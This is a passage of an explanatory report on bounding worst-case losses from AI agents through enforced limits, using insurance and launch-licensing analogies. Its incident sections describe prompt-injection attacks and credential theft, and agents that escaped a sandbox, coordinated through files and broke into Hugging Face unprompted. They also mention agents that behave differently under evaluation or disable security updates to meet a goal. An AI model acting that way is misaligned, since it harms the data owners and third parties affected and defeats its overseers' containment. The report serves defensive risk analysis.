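# Setting worst-case loss bounds for AI agents without relying on their alignment

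## What a worst-case loss bound is

A worst-case loss bound is a figure that losses from an AI agent cannot exceed, whatever the agent does. It holds for a stated period and under stated assumptions about the agent's surroundings: which accounts it can draw on, which files it can open, what stops it and how quickly. A deployer compares the bound with a ceiling, the largest loss that the deployer, an insurer or a regulator will accept. If the bound exceeds the ceiling, the deployer has to restrict the agent's access or leave it switched off.

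Most AI safety work aims at alignment, which means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A worst-case loss bound does not depend on alignment, so it covers cases where alignment training has failed and cases where it has succeeded but a criminal has taken control of the agent. A safety argument based on such a bound relies on what the agent is unable to do, whatever it would tend to do.

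### Agents and the limits of testing them

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working one: a system that pursues a goal for a user by operating tools outside itself. The core of an agent is a model, usually a large language model, that outputs only text. Text can't transfer money by itself, so the developer surrounds the model with software that treats some of its output as commands. In the cycle described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the model emits a tool call, a structured piece of text that names an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and fills in the details. Other software carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The order of calls isn't fixed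 in advance. It depends on what the model reads along the way, some of which comes from strangers through web pages, incoming mail and messages from other agents.

There is thus a gap between the model's output and its effect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this gap the execution boundary and describes it as "the only place enforcement is possible". A component placed there can refuse a call. This report calls that component the enforcer, though the usual term in security texts is "reference monitor".

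Thorough testing can't replace a worst-case loss bound, partly because tests sample only a few of the many possible situations, while an attacker can search for one that works. On a benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in material the agent reads), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. It also warns that they may meet a goal in ways nobody foresaw. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

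Training against known attacks can make a model less safe. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports on a model that developers had trained to reject injected instructions and that scored above 90% on a standard benchmark. When placed in an agent with a tool for deleting user accounts, it carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks that presented the request as routine quality testing. The same model without the training refused. Li and Zhao's explanation is that whether a command to delete user 7731 does harm depends on who asked for it and what they had the right to ask, and the model cannot reliably determine either from the text it receives. They conclude that training cannot install this kind of safety at all. A few experiments cannot establish that, but this section needs only the weaker conclusion that a good test score puts no upper limit on a loss.

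### The definition

Let P be the agent's permissions, the actions it is directly allowed to take. A policy, in the sense of reinforcement learning, is a complete rule for behaviour: for every possible history so far, it gives the probability of each next action. Write Π(P) for the set of all policies that use only actions in P. Let E be the set of ways the surroundings might respond, as far as the stated assumptions allow, including every outcome of chance. And let L(π, e) be the loss in money over the period if the agent follows policy π and the surroundings respond in way e. Then

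B(P) = max L(π, e), over every π in Π(P) and every e in E.

Any number at or above B(P) is a valid worst-case loss bound. Engineers rarely find the maximum exactly, so they use a number that is certainly at least as large.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a related quantity, worst-case value, as the lowest expected value that any policy attains. Worst-case value averages over chance and over the designer's uncertainty about the world, which a loss bound cannot do. Suppose an agent may stake $10,000 on a coin toss, getting the stake back on heads and losing it on tails. The worst policy loses $5,000 on average, but the loss bound is $10,000.

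Adding a permission can never lower B(P), because every policy available before is still available afterwards. This holds even for permissions that look protective. For example, giving the agent the power to cancel a mistaken payment does not lower the bound, because under the most harmful policy the agent would never use that power. Replacing the model with a better-behaved one does not change B(P) either, because the formula does not include the model.

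P lists permissions, but L has to include everything that follows from using them. An agent with permission only to send email may get a colleague to make a payment. Security researchers call this wider reach the agent's authority, and tracing it is most of the work of computing a bound. For some harms, this tracing doesn't produce a finite bound.

### Expected loss, value at risk and the bound

Risk managers more often work with two other figures, expected loss and value at risk. Expected loss is the probability-weighted average over all outcomes. Value at risk is a percentile, the amount that the year's losses will not exceed with a given level of confidence. Insurers' loss estimates rely heavily on it. Article 101 of the European Union's Solvency II directive, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, sets an insurer's required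 capital at the value at risk for 99.5% confidence over one year. *Solvency Risks*, by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes this as the maximum annual loss to expect on average once every 200 years.

Expected loss, value at risk and a worst-case bound can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A firm gives an agent sole use of an account holding $100,000, from which it pays suppliers for a year. The bank allows no overdraft, nobody adds money to the account, and the agent can reach nothing else of value. The firm's analysts estimate that nothing goes wrong in 98% of years, the agent wastes $2,000 on duplicate payments in 1.8%, and somebody hijacks it and empties the account in 0.2%. The expected loss is 0.018 × $2,000 + 0.002 × $100,000, or $236. The 99.5% value at risk is $2,000, because losses stay at or below that amount in 99.8% of years. The worst-case bound is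 $100,000, the full balance of the account.

Now suppose the analysts were wrong about hijacking, and the true chance is 1% (with quiet years making up the remaining 97.2%).

| Measure | Hijack chance 0.2% | Hijack chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $236 | $1,036 |
| 99.5% value at risk | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years | $41,200 | $100,000 |
| Worst-case loss bound | $100,000 | $100,000 |

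Value at risk jumps fiftyfold because the disaster has moved from just beyond the percentile to just inside it. This is an old complaint about the measure. The CFA Institute (2013), summarising research on the financial crisis, attributed its shortcomings to its failure to project a worst-case loss or to model anything past the confidence level. The third row shows expected shortfall, which the Basel Committee of banking supervisors suggested as a replacement. It includes losses beyond the percentile, but calculating it still requires the probabilities.

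For an agent, those probabilities are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. A motor insurer has decades of accident records, while the deployer of a new model has a few months of records, probably from an older model. An attacker may also change tactics soon after the analysts finish. The bound needs no probabilities, but it doesn't show how likely the $100,000 loss is. A firm deciding whether the agent is worth running still needs at least a rough estimate of expected loss.

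### One calculation for three kinds of agent

Consider an honest agent, a faulty agent that misreads invoices, and a compromised agent whose every output is chosen by an adversary. The adversary may be an outside attacker or the model itself, pursuing its own aims. Each agent follows some policy in Π(P), so none can cause a loss greater than B(P). The compromised agent can follow any policy in the set, including the worst, so its largest possible loss is also an upper bound for the other two. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know which agent is running.

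A failure can be hard to classify even after it happens. Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent ordinary-looking instructions that included copying the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The employee meant no harm, and the model did what its user asked. A rule that denied the agent access to the credentials would have prevented the theft without anyone having to classify the failure.

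Muruaga built an evaluation on the same reasoning. He inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one and recorded whether the enforcer stopped it, rather than testing whether the model fell for the attack. On AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on tool-using agents, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. Elsewhere, the checks cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. These are large improvements on average, but a reduction to 12.1% does little to lower a worst-case bound, because an adversary who learns which calls get through will make those calls. The bound has to include the full loss they could cause.

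B(P) will usually overstate the actual loss, sometimes by a great deal. Marklund and colleagues point out that the central worry about misaligned AI is not malice. An AI with a badly specified goal would tend to do less damage than an equally capable one seeking the worst outcome, just as people who clear a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but less than people who set out to torture them. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure catastrophe by a milder standard, roughly the undoing of what human activity has achieved. This seems right for theoretical work on misalignment, but someone setting a limit for a particular deployment also has to account for attackers who take over agents. Even if most attackers want money more than maximum damage, the deployer cannot say in advance which damage will suit them. A designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned also cannot tailor the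 arrangement to its alignment, as *Friend or Foe* (2025) notes in a formal model of delegation.

### What the bound still assumes

When the formula leaves out the model, the bound depends instead on trusting that the enforcer works, the list of actions is complete, and the value assigned to each loss is correct.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested the first two. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations had no internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal service. They left messages for one another by writing files into the service. They also exploited flaws in it so that it sent internet requests for them, and from there they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to. An analyst who had written down "may install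 packages" and trusted the isolation would have put the possible loss to outsiders at zero. *Subjects, Not Authors* observes that the agents were held in by the boundary that could be enforced, not the one their operator intended.

B(P) does not depend on the agent's intentions, but it assumes that the enforcer works, which depends on the agent's skill at breaking the enforcer. OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable skill soon, so a bound that was sound for one model may need a stronger enforcer to remain sound for a newer one.

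A list can be incomplete even if nobody breaks in. Anthropic's desktop agent was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to work. An outside tester showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Every message went to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function reachable through it.

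Prices get less attention. Muruaga proves that the set of resources a compromised agent can reach never grows as one agent hands work to another, as long as each hand-off only narrows the permissions and carries over the budget already spent. The budget uses a harm score between 0 and 1 for each resource, which somebody assigns at deployment. The theorem holds even if those scores are badly chosen. If a firm prices a leaked customer record at $5 and the real cost is $150, a sound limit of 10,000 records gives a bound of $50,000 on a loss that can reach $1.5 million.

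These assumptions are still easier to examine than a model's aims, because an engineer can read the code of a spending limit and try to bypass it.

### Older forms of the idea

Computer scientists had stated the principle of least privilege by the mid-1970s: every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In the terms above, this means keeping P small, which can lower the bound B(P) but never raise it. However, the principle doesn't set a value for the bound, so an agent with the fewest permissions its job allows may still be able to lose more than its owner can bear.

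The worst-case half of the idea comes from "assume breach." The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells defenders to operate as though an adversary were already inside the network. In one of its examples, an insider gains access with valid credentials, but the surrounding restrictions limit the damage. Applied to an AI agent, this assumption means treating the agent itself as compromised.

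The chemical industry reached a similar position after explosions such as the one at Flixborough, England, in 1974. A temporary pipe connection failed at a plant there and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour, which exploded and killed 28 people (NSPE, *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*). Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI argued for removing the hazard itself, where the usual remedy would have been more alarms, interlocks and procedures. He made the case in a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to the engineering magazine CEP (2012). In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he wrote that the best protection is to use so little of a dangerous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes. He distinguished this from equipment that has to act, such as a water spray, and from protection that only has to stay in place, such as fire insulation, which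 a worker can take off and forget to put back. For an agent, a monitor that raises an alarm resembles the spray, an enforcer resembles the insulation, and an account with only $100,000 in it resembles the small inventory. Kletz added that such designs do not bring absolute safety, and the same caution applies to agents.

### Why developers took it up

Developers had little reason to think in these terms before agents, because a chatbot can only produce text. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It calls the damage the "blast radius", a security engineering term for the harm still possible within the enforced limits. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, but the blast radius grows as capabilities and access expand. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused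 to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services; by 2026 such access was routine. The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that potential damage scales with the permissions a user has granted.

Expected loss can rise even when failures become rarer. If training makes failures ten times rarer but the loss from a failure grows a hundredfold, expected loss rises tenfold and the worst-case loss rises a hundredfold. Further training can limit expected loss by making failures rarer still, but the worst case changes only when someone changes what the agent can access. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly as safeguards mature and defenders harden the systems such models could attack.

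## Setting the ceiling on loss

To call a blast radius too high, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a developer has to compare it with a ceiling. Analyzing the agent can't determine that ceiling, because it depends on how much loss people can withstand and how much they are willing to risk. Someone has to choose it, preferably before anyone calculates the bound, because a firm that already knows its bound is $3 million will be tempted to decide that it can tolerate $4 million.

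### Whose loss, in what unit, over what period

A company with $2 million in assets can lose little more than $2 million itself, because it then goes bankrupt and others bear the rest. If its agent destroys data worth $20 million to its customers, they bear at least $18 million of the loss. A ceiling based on the company's own capital therefore protects only its owners. Customers can at least read the contract and go elsewhere. Third parties, such as people whose details appear in a customer's files, have no such choice, so the law usually has to protect them.

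Money is the most convenient unit, since analysts can add it up and compare it with a firm's capital or an insurance policy. But every loss then needs a price, and prices can be wrong, as with the underpriced customer records. A deployer can avoid some of these problems by setting a separate ceiling for each kind of loss. A clinic that lets an agent book appointments might accept the loss of $50,000, the leak of 500 patient records and four hours without bookings, but no injuries. The bound must then be at or below the ceiling in every unit, though the clinic's insurer will still want a figure in dollars.

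Hours of outage are easy to leave out of a loss estimate. *The great confusion in loss estimation* (Sølvsten and Herwig, 2022) reports that nearly every major property insurance loss includes some business interruption, which usually makes up most of the total. It adds that insurers model interruption far less well than physical damage.

The period a ceiling covers matters as much as the amount. A compromised agent might cause a new incident every hour, so a ceiling of $10,000 per incident would permit $240,000 in losses a day. The deployer also has to decide which period a loss counts toward. A thief may copy records in March and use them the following year, so a yearly ceiling should cover all the harm from that year's actions, even if it appears later.

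A deployer can base its ceiling on capital, insurance or law. It can work out how much it could lose and still keep trading, or how much an insurer would pay, although a policy limit caps only the insurer's payment, not the loss itself. A regulator can also prescribe how large a loss an operator must be able to pay for. If several figures apply to the same loss, the deployer has to use the lowest.

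### Three estimates for one fire

Fire insurers have long had to estimate how bad a loss could get, and they do so by assuming that some protections fail. They have no common standard for this, and Sølvsten and Herwig count nine widely used definitions. These differ mainly in how far the estimator relies on protection systems such as sprinklers and alarms, firefighting, and structural separation (open space or free-standing fire walls).

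Three of the nine are enough to show the method, and Korn (2018) explains them from an insurance broker's point of view in *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late*. Normal loss expectancy is the loss when all the protection works. Probable maximum loss assumes that some of the protection is impaired, normally a single sprinkler system, for example because someone has left a valve closed. Maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the sprinklers don't work, the fire brigade doesn't arrive and the building holds as much combustible material as it ever does. The fire then stops only at a substantial fire wall or a wide gap, or when it runs out of fuel.

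Suppose a warehouse has two halves with a solid fire wall between them. The building and stock in the east half are worth $40 million, and losing that half would cost another $60 million in trade. The west half is worth $20 million, with $30 million of trade depending on it, so the worst single fire would be one that starts in the east.

| Estimate | What fails | What burns | Property | Lost trade | Total |
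|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal loss expectancy | Nothing | A few racks | $0.4m | $0.6m | $1m |
| Probable maximum loss | One sprinkler system | A quarter of the east half | $10m | $15m | $25m |
| Maximum foreseeable loss | All sprinklers and the fire brigade | The whole east half | $40m | $60m | $100m |

If the owner installs better sprinklers, the first two totals may fall, but the third stays at $100 million. To reduce it, the owner has to change the building or its contents. A second wall dividing the east half into two equal parts would leave three compartments worth $50 million each and lower the maximum foreseeable loss to $50 million.

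The wall limits the estimated loss only if it is solid. Sølvsten and Herwig describe reinsurers' rules for a related figure, estimated maximum loss. Under these rules, the estimator assumes that sprinklers fail and magnetically operated fire doors don't close, but that fully sealed fire walls normally hold. If the original wall had a magnetically operated door, the estimator would assume that the fire reached the west half, and the total would be $150 million.

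Sprinklers work most of the time, but fire has caused losses at several sprinklered warehouses of more than a million square feet since 1982, according to Risk Logic's *4 Critical Loss Lessons from Large Warehouse Fires* (2023). Warehouse fires in the US have become much rarer since 1980, but the property damage they cause has grown. Korn reports that insurers who specialise in well-protected buildings tend to use maximum foreseeable loss, which ignores the sprinklers. These insurers offer more cover on each building, so they have more to lose if the protection fails.

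### Walls and sprinklers for an agent

The fire insurers' distinction resembles the one Kletz drew between insulation and a water spray. For an AI agent, hard limits such as a prepaid balance or a password that the agent never receives count as walls. Activity monitors, human approval and classifiers count as sprinklers, because they have to detect trouble and react in time. The section on enforcement covers how well human approval and classifiers perform in practice.

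One way to test whether a component caps the worst-case loss is to ask what happens when it stops working. If a monitoring service crashes and payments continue, the service may reduce losses but does not cap them. If the bank refuses every payment that the enforcer has not approved, a crash stops the payments, so the enforcer can count as a cap. A spending limit that an employee can raise at the agent's request is not a firm cap, because the agent may get it raised by asking.

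A deployer can adapt all three estimates. Normal loss expectancy becomes the loss from the agent's ordinary mistakes when every check works, which helps in deciding whether the agent is worth using. Probable maximum loss becomes the loss when one check is down. To compare with the ceiling, though, the deployer needs the counterpart of maximum foreseeable loss, in which only hard limits count. It is safer to write out the assumptions behind each estimate than to rely on its name, because usage varies. Sølvsten and Herwig define probable maximum loss more severely than Korn does, assuming that all the sprinklers and alarms are ineffective, and PML can also stand for *possible* maximum loss.

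Even maximum foreseeable loss is not a worst-case loss bound, since Korn leaves out a plane landing on the building. The most severe of the nine definitions, catastrophic loss, allows explosions to cross any separation but still excludes sabotage, which is the main case for a compromised agent. An arsonist could light a fire in each half of the warehouse and destroy $150 million without breaching the wall, because the wall limits only what one fire can burn. Some guidelines for estimated maximum loss ask the estimator to consider simultaneous arson in several parts of a site. The equivalent for an agent with ten accounts, each with its own limit, is to assume that it empties all ten.

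### The US rule for rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Before a launch, the operator has to show that it could pay for the "maximum probable loss". The federal regulation *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (eCFR) defines this as the greatest dollar loss from bodily injury or property damage that can reasonably be expected from the launch or re-entry. Losses to third parties count as reasonably expected if their probability is at least one in ten million, and losses involving government property and personnel count if it is at least one in 100,000. The FAA says the thresholds differ because the government accepts more risk than the uninvolved public does.

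Under the rule, the launch company, its customers, their contractors, the crew and any passengers are not third parties. These groups sign agreements giving up claims against one another, while people living under the flight path keep their right to claim.

In a report to Congress, the FAA describes how it calculates the figure. Its software simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable moment of failure and every way the failing rocket might behave. For each accident, it predicts where the debris lands and how many people die or suffer serious injury. It then adds up the probabilities to get a curve showing the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA takes the number of casualties at which that chance crosses one in ten million and values each casualty at $3 million. A similar curve covers damage to buildings.

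Suppose a hypothetical launch has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10 or more casualties, a one-in-ten-million chance of 30 or more, and a one-in-a-billion chance of 300 or more. Leaving property aside, the maximum probable loss is 30 × $3 million, or $90 million. An accident with 300 casualties would cost $900 million at the same rate per casualty, but that possibility doesn't affect the maximum probable loss. The FAA warns on its *Financial Responsibility* web page that "Maximum probable loss is NOT the maximum possible loss" and that costs may exceed the estimate.

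The operator can cover the amount with insurance, money in escrow or its own reserves. The FAA can't require more than $500 million of coverage for third-party claims or $100 million for government property, however large the calculated loss. It must require less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. The damage can therefore exceed the required coverage.

Above the required insurance, the US government pays third-party claims up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, provided Congress appropriates the money. Beyond that, the operator or whoever else is legally responsible is liable. SpaceNews reported that a defence bill extended the government's share to September 2028. In the hypothetical launch, insurers would pay $90 million of the $900 million and the government would pay the other $810 million. If an AI deployer copied the formula without government backing,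 victims would bear the $810 million unless the deployer could pay it.

Two other features of the rule would transfer badly to AI agents. It counts only bodily injury and damage to tangible property, so a stolen database or an emptied bank account would count as zero. It also sets the threshold per launch, so the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. SpaceX has proposed launching 456 Starships a year from Texas (Grush, 2026, *SpaceX Plan to Launch 456 Starships a Year in Texas Under Review*). If each launch had a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding its insured amount, the chance over a year would be about one in 22,000. An agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day with the same odds per task would have roughly a 31% chance of exceeding its limit at least once in a year, assuming that tasks fail independently.

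### The dispute over the threshold

The FAA chose the figure of one in ten million to produce a measurable maximum probable loss, and did not derive it from accident statistics. When it proposed the rule in 1996, it reasoned that launches from federal sites were already so safe that the chance of any third-party casualty should be no greater than about one in a million. A threshold of one in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero, so nobody would have needed insurance, which the FAA did not think Congress had intended.

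The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) quotes this history and recommends raising the probability threshold to one in a million, which would reduce the insurance operators have to buy. The required cover is often around $100 million per licence. The committee, an advisory body with members from the aerospace and aviation industries, considers $300–400 million unreasonable and probably unobtainable across the industry. The new threshold would also match the safety limit on the risk to any one person. The FAA told the committee that today's launches would probably still need more than negligible cover at that threshold, which weakens the original objection.

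The committee also points to about 1,000 US launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. That is a good record, but it is statistically compatible with a risk as high as 3 in 1,000 per launch, at 95% confidence, so it can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million. Nearly all the evidence about risks that small comes from the simulations, and the committee complains that the FAA denied it full access to the reports behind them.

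The dollar value assigned to each casualty matters just as much. The FAA adopted $3 million in 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. The limit on the government's share, which the law adjusts for inflation, had roughly doubled by 2016, but the $3 million figure stayed the same. A study for the FAA suggested roughly doubling it. The committee wants to keep $3 million, even though it cites an average of $5.2 million for deaths in light aircraft and similar accidents. It argues that other parts of the calculation are already cautious and the figure has to cover injuries as well as deaths.

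For the invented launch, these two choices alone can change the result sixfold:

| Probability threshold | $3m per casualty | $6m per casualty |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | $90m | $180m |
| One in a million | $30m | $60m |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the calculation well before the committee met. In 2012 it argued that the method, which dated from the late 1980s, needed updating. The FAA replaced its casualty model, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) concluded that the $3 million figure was probably too low and could expose the government to more risk than Congress intended. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) added that the FAA had changed its method without re-examining the probability thresholds. GAO still listed its recommendation to re-examine them as open in May 2026,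 and the one-in-ten-million threshold was still in force in July.

The launch rule is a useful model for an AI deployer or regulator publishing the inputs to a loss ceiling. Anyone can look up who counts as a third party, what a casualty costs and who pays for each layer of loss, and can then object to a particular number. The same history suggests setting a review date for every price.

### When an adversary chooses the event

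A probability threshold makes sense for rocket debris because where it lands is a matter of chance. An accident that would kill 300 people needs an unlikely combination of failure, timing and wind, so larger losses are progressively rarer. But an attacker who has taken over an agent can deliberately cause the largest loss possible.

Let q be the chance that an adversary takes control of the agent during the year, and suppose that this always causes the maximum loss, B(P). Then the probability of losing at least x is about q for every x between the cost of ordinary errors and B(P), and zero above B(P). The "probable" maximum is therefore the entire worst-case bound if q is above the threshold, but covers only ordinary errors if q is below it.

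If the FAA's threshold is applied per year, an analyst could leave attackers out only by showing that a takeover happens less than once in ten million years. No operating record could show that, and Anthropic's prompt injection results give no reason to expect it. So for any agent that reads material from strangers, a threshold this strict gives the same answer as the worst-case bound. A looser threshold, such as one in 200, makes the answer depend on a guess about q, which was also the weakness of value at risk in the earlier example.

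Real attackers don't always take everything, and insurers price burglary and other deliberate crimes from past claims. Those claims can support an estimate of the average loss, but they are much weaker evidence about a rare, very large attack, especially against a new kind of target. Reinsurers have had the same difficulty with terrorism. TransRe's *Fire Following Terrorism* (2017) offers an approach to estimating fire losses after an attack, but describes it as guidance, not an ultimate solution. Insurers also can't always avoid the problem by excluding deliberate acts, because some US states require them to cover fire after a terrorist attack even if the policy excludes terrorism.

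A deployer can use scenarios to examine a ceiling without estimating q. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has its syndicates estimate their losses from specified disasters and uses the results when assessing how much capital they need. A deployer could similarly work out what would happen if an attacker controlled the agent on the busiest day of the year while the monitoring was down. This helps managers decide whether they could tolerate a loss as large as the ceiling they have chosen. Scenarios are less reliable for finding the bound, because they include only events that somebody thought of. A single scenario with a loss above the claimed bound disproves it, but the bound could still be wrong if every scenario tried falls below it.

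## Listing what the agent can reach

A worst-case loss bound has to start from what the agent can access, because an attacker can use any of that access, including parts that no scenario covers. The analyst therefore needs to list everything the agent can affect and the worst use of each item.

The numbers from here on come from an invented example, an online shop whose agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds and writes replies. The agent can pay refunds of up to $200 each, at most 30 an hour, and no more than $5,000 in total per calendar day. Each day it can open up to 500 customer records and send up to 300 emails. It writes the emails in its own words and can send them to any address, since customers often write from addresses the shop has never seen. If it starts doing harm at the beginning of a holiday weekend, 72 hours may pass before someone cuts off its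 access, so its halting time is 72 hours. We assume for now that components outside the agent enforce all these limits.

### Making the list

The analyst first lists the agent's tools, the credentials those tools use (keys and passwords), the data stores the agent can read or change, and the destinations it can send things to. The refund agent has three tools, for refunds, look-ups and mail. Each tool holds one credential, which the agent never sees. The data stores are the customer database and the shop's mailbox, and the destinations are the payment company and any email address.

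Credentials need their own entries because a key often allows more than its tool was built to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) counts every operation an agent can cause, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach", as part of the agent's effective authority. If the refund tool's payment key could also change the bank account that receives the shop's takings, a flaw in the tool could cost the shop far more than $5,000 a day. In this example, the shop has obtained a key that can only pay refunds. An approved address can also allow more than intended, as Anthropic found when its desktop agent uploaded files through one.

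Next comes the worst single use of each item. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, offer a usable checklist of eight ways an agent can hurt its own deployer:

- leaking credentials
- exposing infrastructure
- exposing private data
- betraying business confidences
- destroying assets
- smuggling data out through approved tools
- falling under an attacker's lasting control
- acting beyond its authority

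In one of their cases, Air Canada's chatbot promised refund terms that the airline had not authorised, and the promise was legally binding. So the shop can't assume that its $200 limit covers refunds the agent merely promises by email. The checklist leaves out harm to customers and strangers, so the analyst has to add it if the ceiling includes such harm.

The analyst then marks which effects the shop can undo, and by when. A deadline only helps if somebody will act before it passes. If the payment company lets the shop cancel a refund for two hours, an attacker can still finish the day's refunds over a holiday weekend long before anyone looks, so the list should treat refunds as final. A backup makes a deleted file recoverable if the agent can't delete the backup too, but nobody can reliably undo a leak.

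The shop's 72-hour halting time has to include both stopping the agent and revoking its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that these are separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service holding a valid access token, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Finally, the analyst traces the consequences of each effect. An email may reach a person, or a program that opens a support ticket, and either may do something the agent couldn't. The analyst lists what each recipient could do in response, then what that could lead to, until nothing new appears. The analyst also checks tools in combination. Looking up a record and sending an email are each routine, but together they can leak the customer database. One email can carry all 500 of the day's records, so the limit of 300 emails doesn't reduce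 that leak.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to groups of agents. Under its approach, an agent's exposure includes the actions of every other agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries. This can overstate the danger, because an agent can't always control the agents it influences. A worst-case bound should err in that direction unless the analyst can show that a particular link is harmless.

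A diagram of boxes and arrows can overstate or understate what an agent can reach, according to *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026). Simple arrows can't express that a payment needs two approvals, so the diagram may put the payment within reach of an agent that can deceive only one approver, which makes the loss bound too high. The diagram can also make two approvers look independent when the same administrator can reset both their passwords. Missing that connection can make the bound too low, so that actual losses could exceed it.

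### OpenAI's measures and Apollo Research's framework

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface covers the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

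For the refund agent, the reachable surface includes every customer record, since the agent can choose which ones to open. The effective blast radius accounts for the limit of 500 a day. Refunds of $200 or less don't need a second decision, so the maximum completed effect covers everything the agent can do within its limits until somebody cuts it off.

OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply restricts what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, which could leave by other paths. The measures are a quick way to find where a deployment needs stronger controls, but they don't produce a dollar figure. The guide also describes blast radius in one place as the *plausible* harm remaining after controls, while a worst-case bound has to include implausible harm too.

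*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes sorting the same information into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The framework is meant for policymakers worried about losing control of much more advanced AI. Deployment context is the system's purpose and setting. A military AI that transcribes archives, for example, poses a different risk from one that helps select targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access or a mail server. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. An AI might have the technical access needed to read a social media site, for instance, but no permission to post there.

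Stix and colleagues set aside capabilities, meaning what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensities, meaning what it tends to do in practice. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of or at what level they become dangerous, but a deployer can inspect and change an agent's access today. The formula for B(P) omits the model for much the same reason.

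The advice from Stix and colleagues also suits an inventory. For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it and considers every action it would make possible, then restricts the affordances the task doesn't need. The deployer should also allow for the possibility that a future AI will persuade its users to grant it more access. Stix and colleagues concede that the restrictions make AI less useful and that a sufficiently advanced system might get around them.

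Lacking a permission limits a compromised agent only if something enforces the restriction. If the only barrier to posting is a sentence in the agent's instructions, posting belongs on the list of what the agent can reach.

### Permission and authority

The final step of the inventory depends on the distinction between permission and authority in Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. A program's permissions determine what it may do to things it can access directly. Its authority also includes effects it can cause through permitted interactions with others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission, and neither of them has broken the system's rules.

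The agent's authority depends on how other programs behave, which an analyst can't generally predict. But the analyst can get a cautious answer from a map of which programs may contact which others. If no path connects the agent to a file, it can't read the file by permitted means. If a path exists, it might be able to. Treating every program along the path as hostile is safe, but often gives a very loose bound. Miller and Shapiro show that the analyst can tighten the bound by taking some programs' code into account. For example, if a payment company's software won't refund an order twice, the analyst can count one refund per order, as long as the list records that assumption.

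An analyst can't check how a person will respond by reading code, so if a clerk can pay $10,000 without a second signature, the analyst has to assume that a persuasive email from the agent could get the clerk to pay it.

The way a program receives its inputs also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. Because the user could type any name, the program has to be able to open everything the user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command interpreter opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access.

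The shop's look-up tool works like `cp`, because it accepts any customer number. A tighter design would give the agent only the record of the customer whose email it is answering. The agent could then do the same job with much less authority.

### The confused deputy

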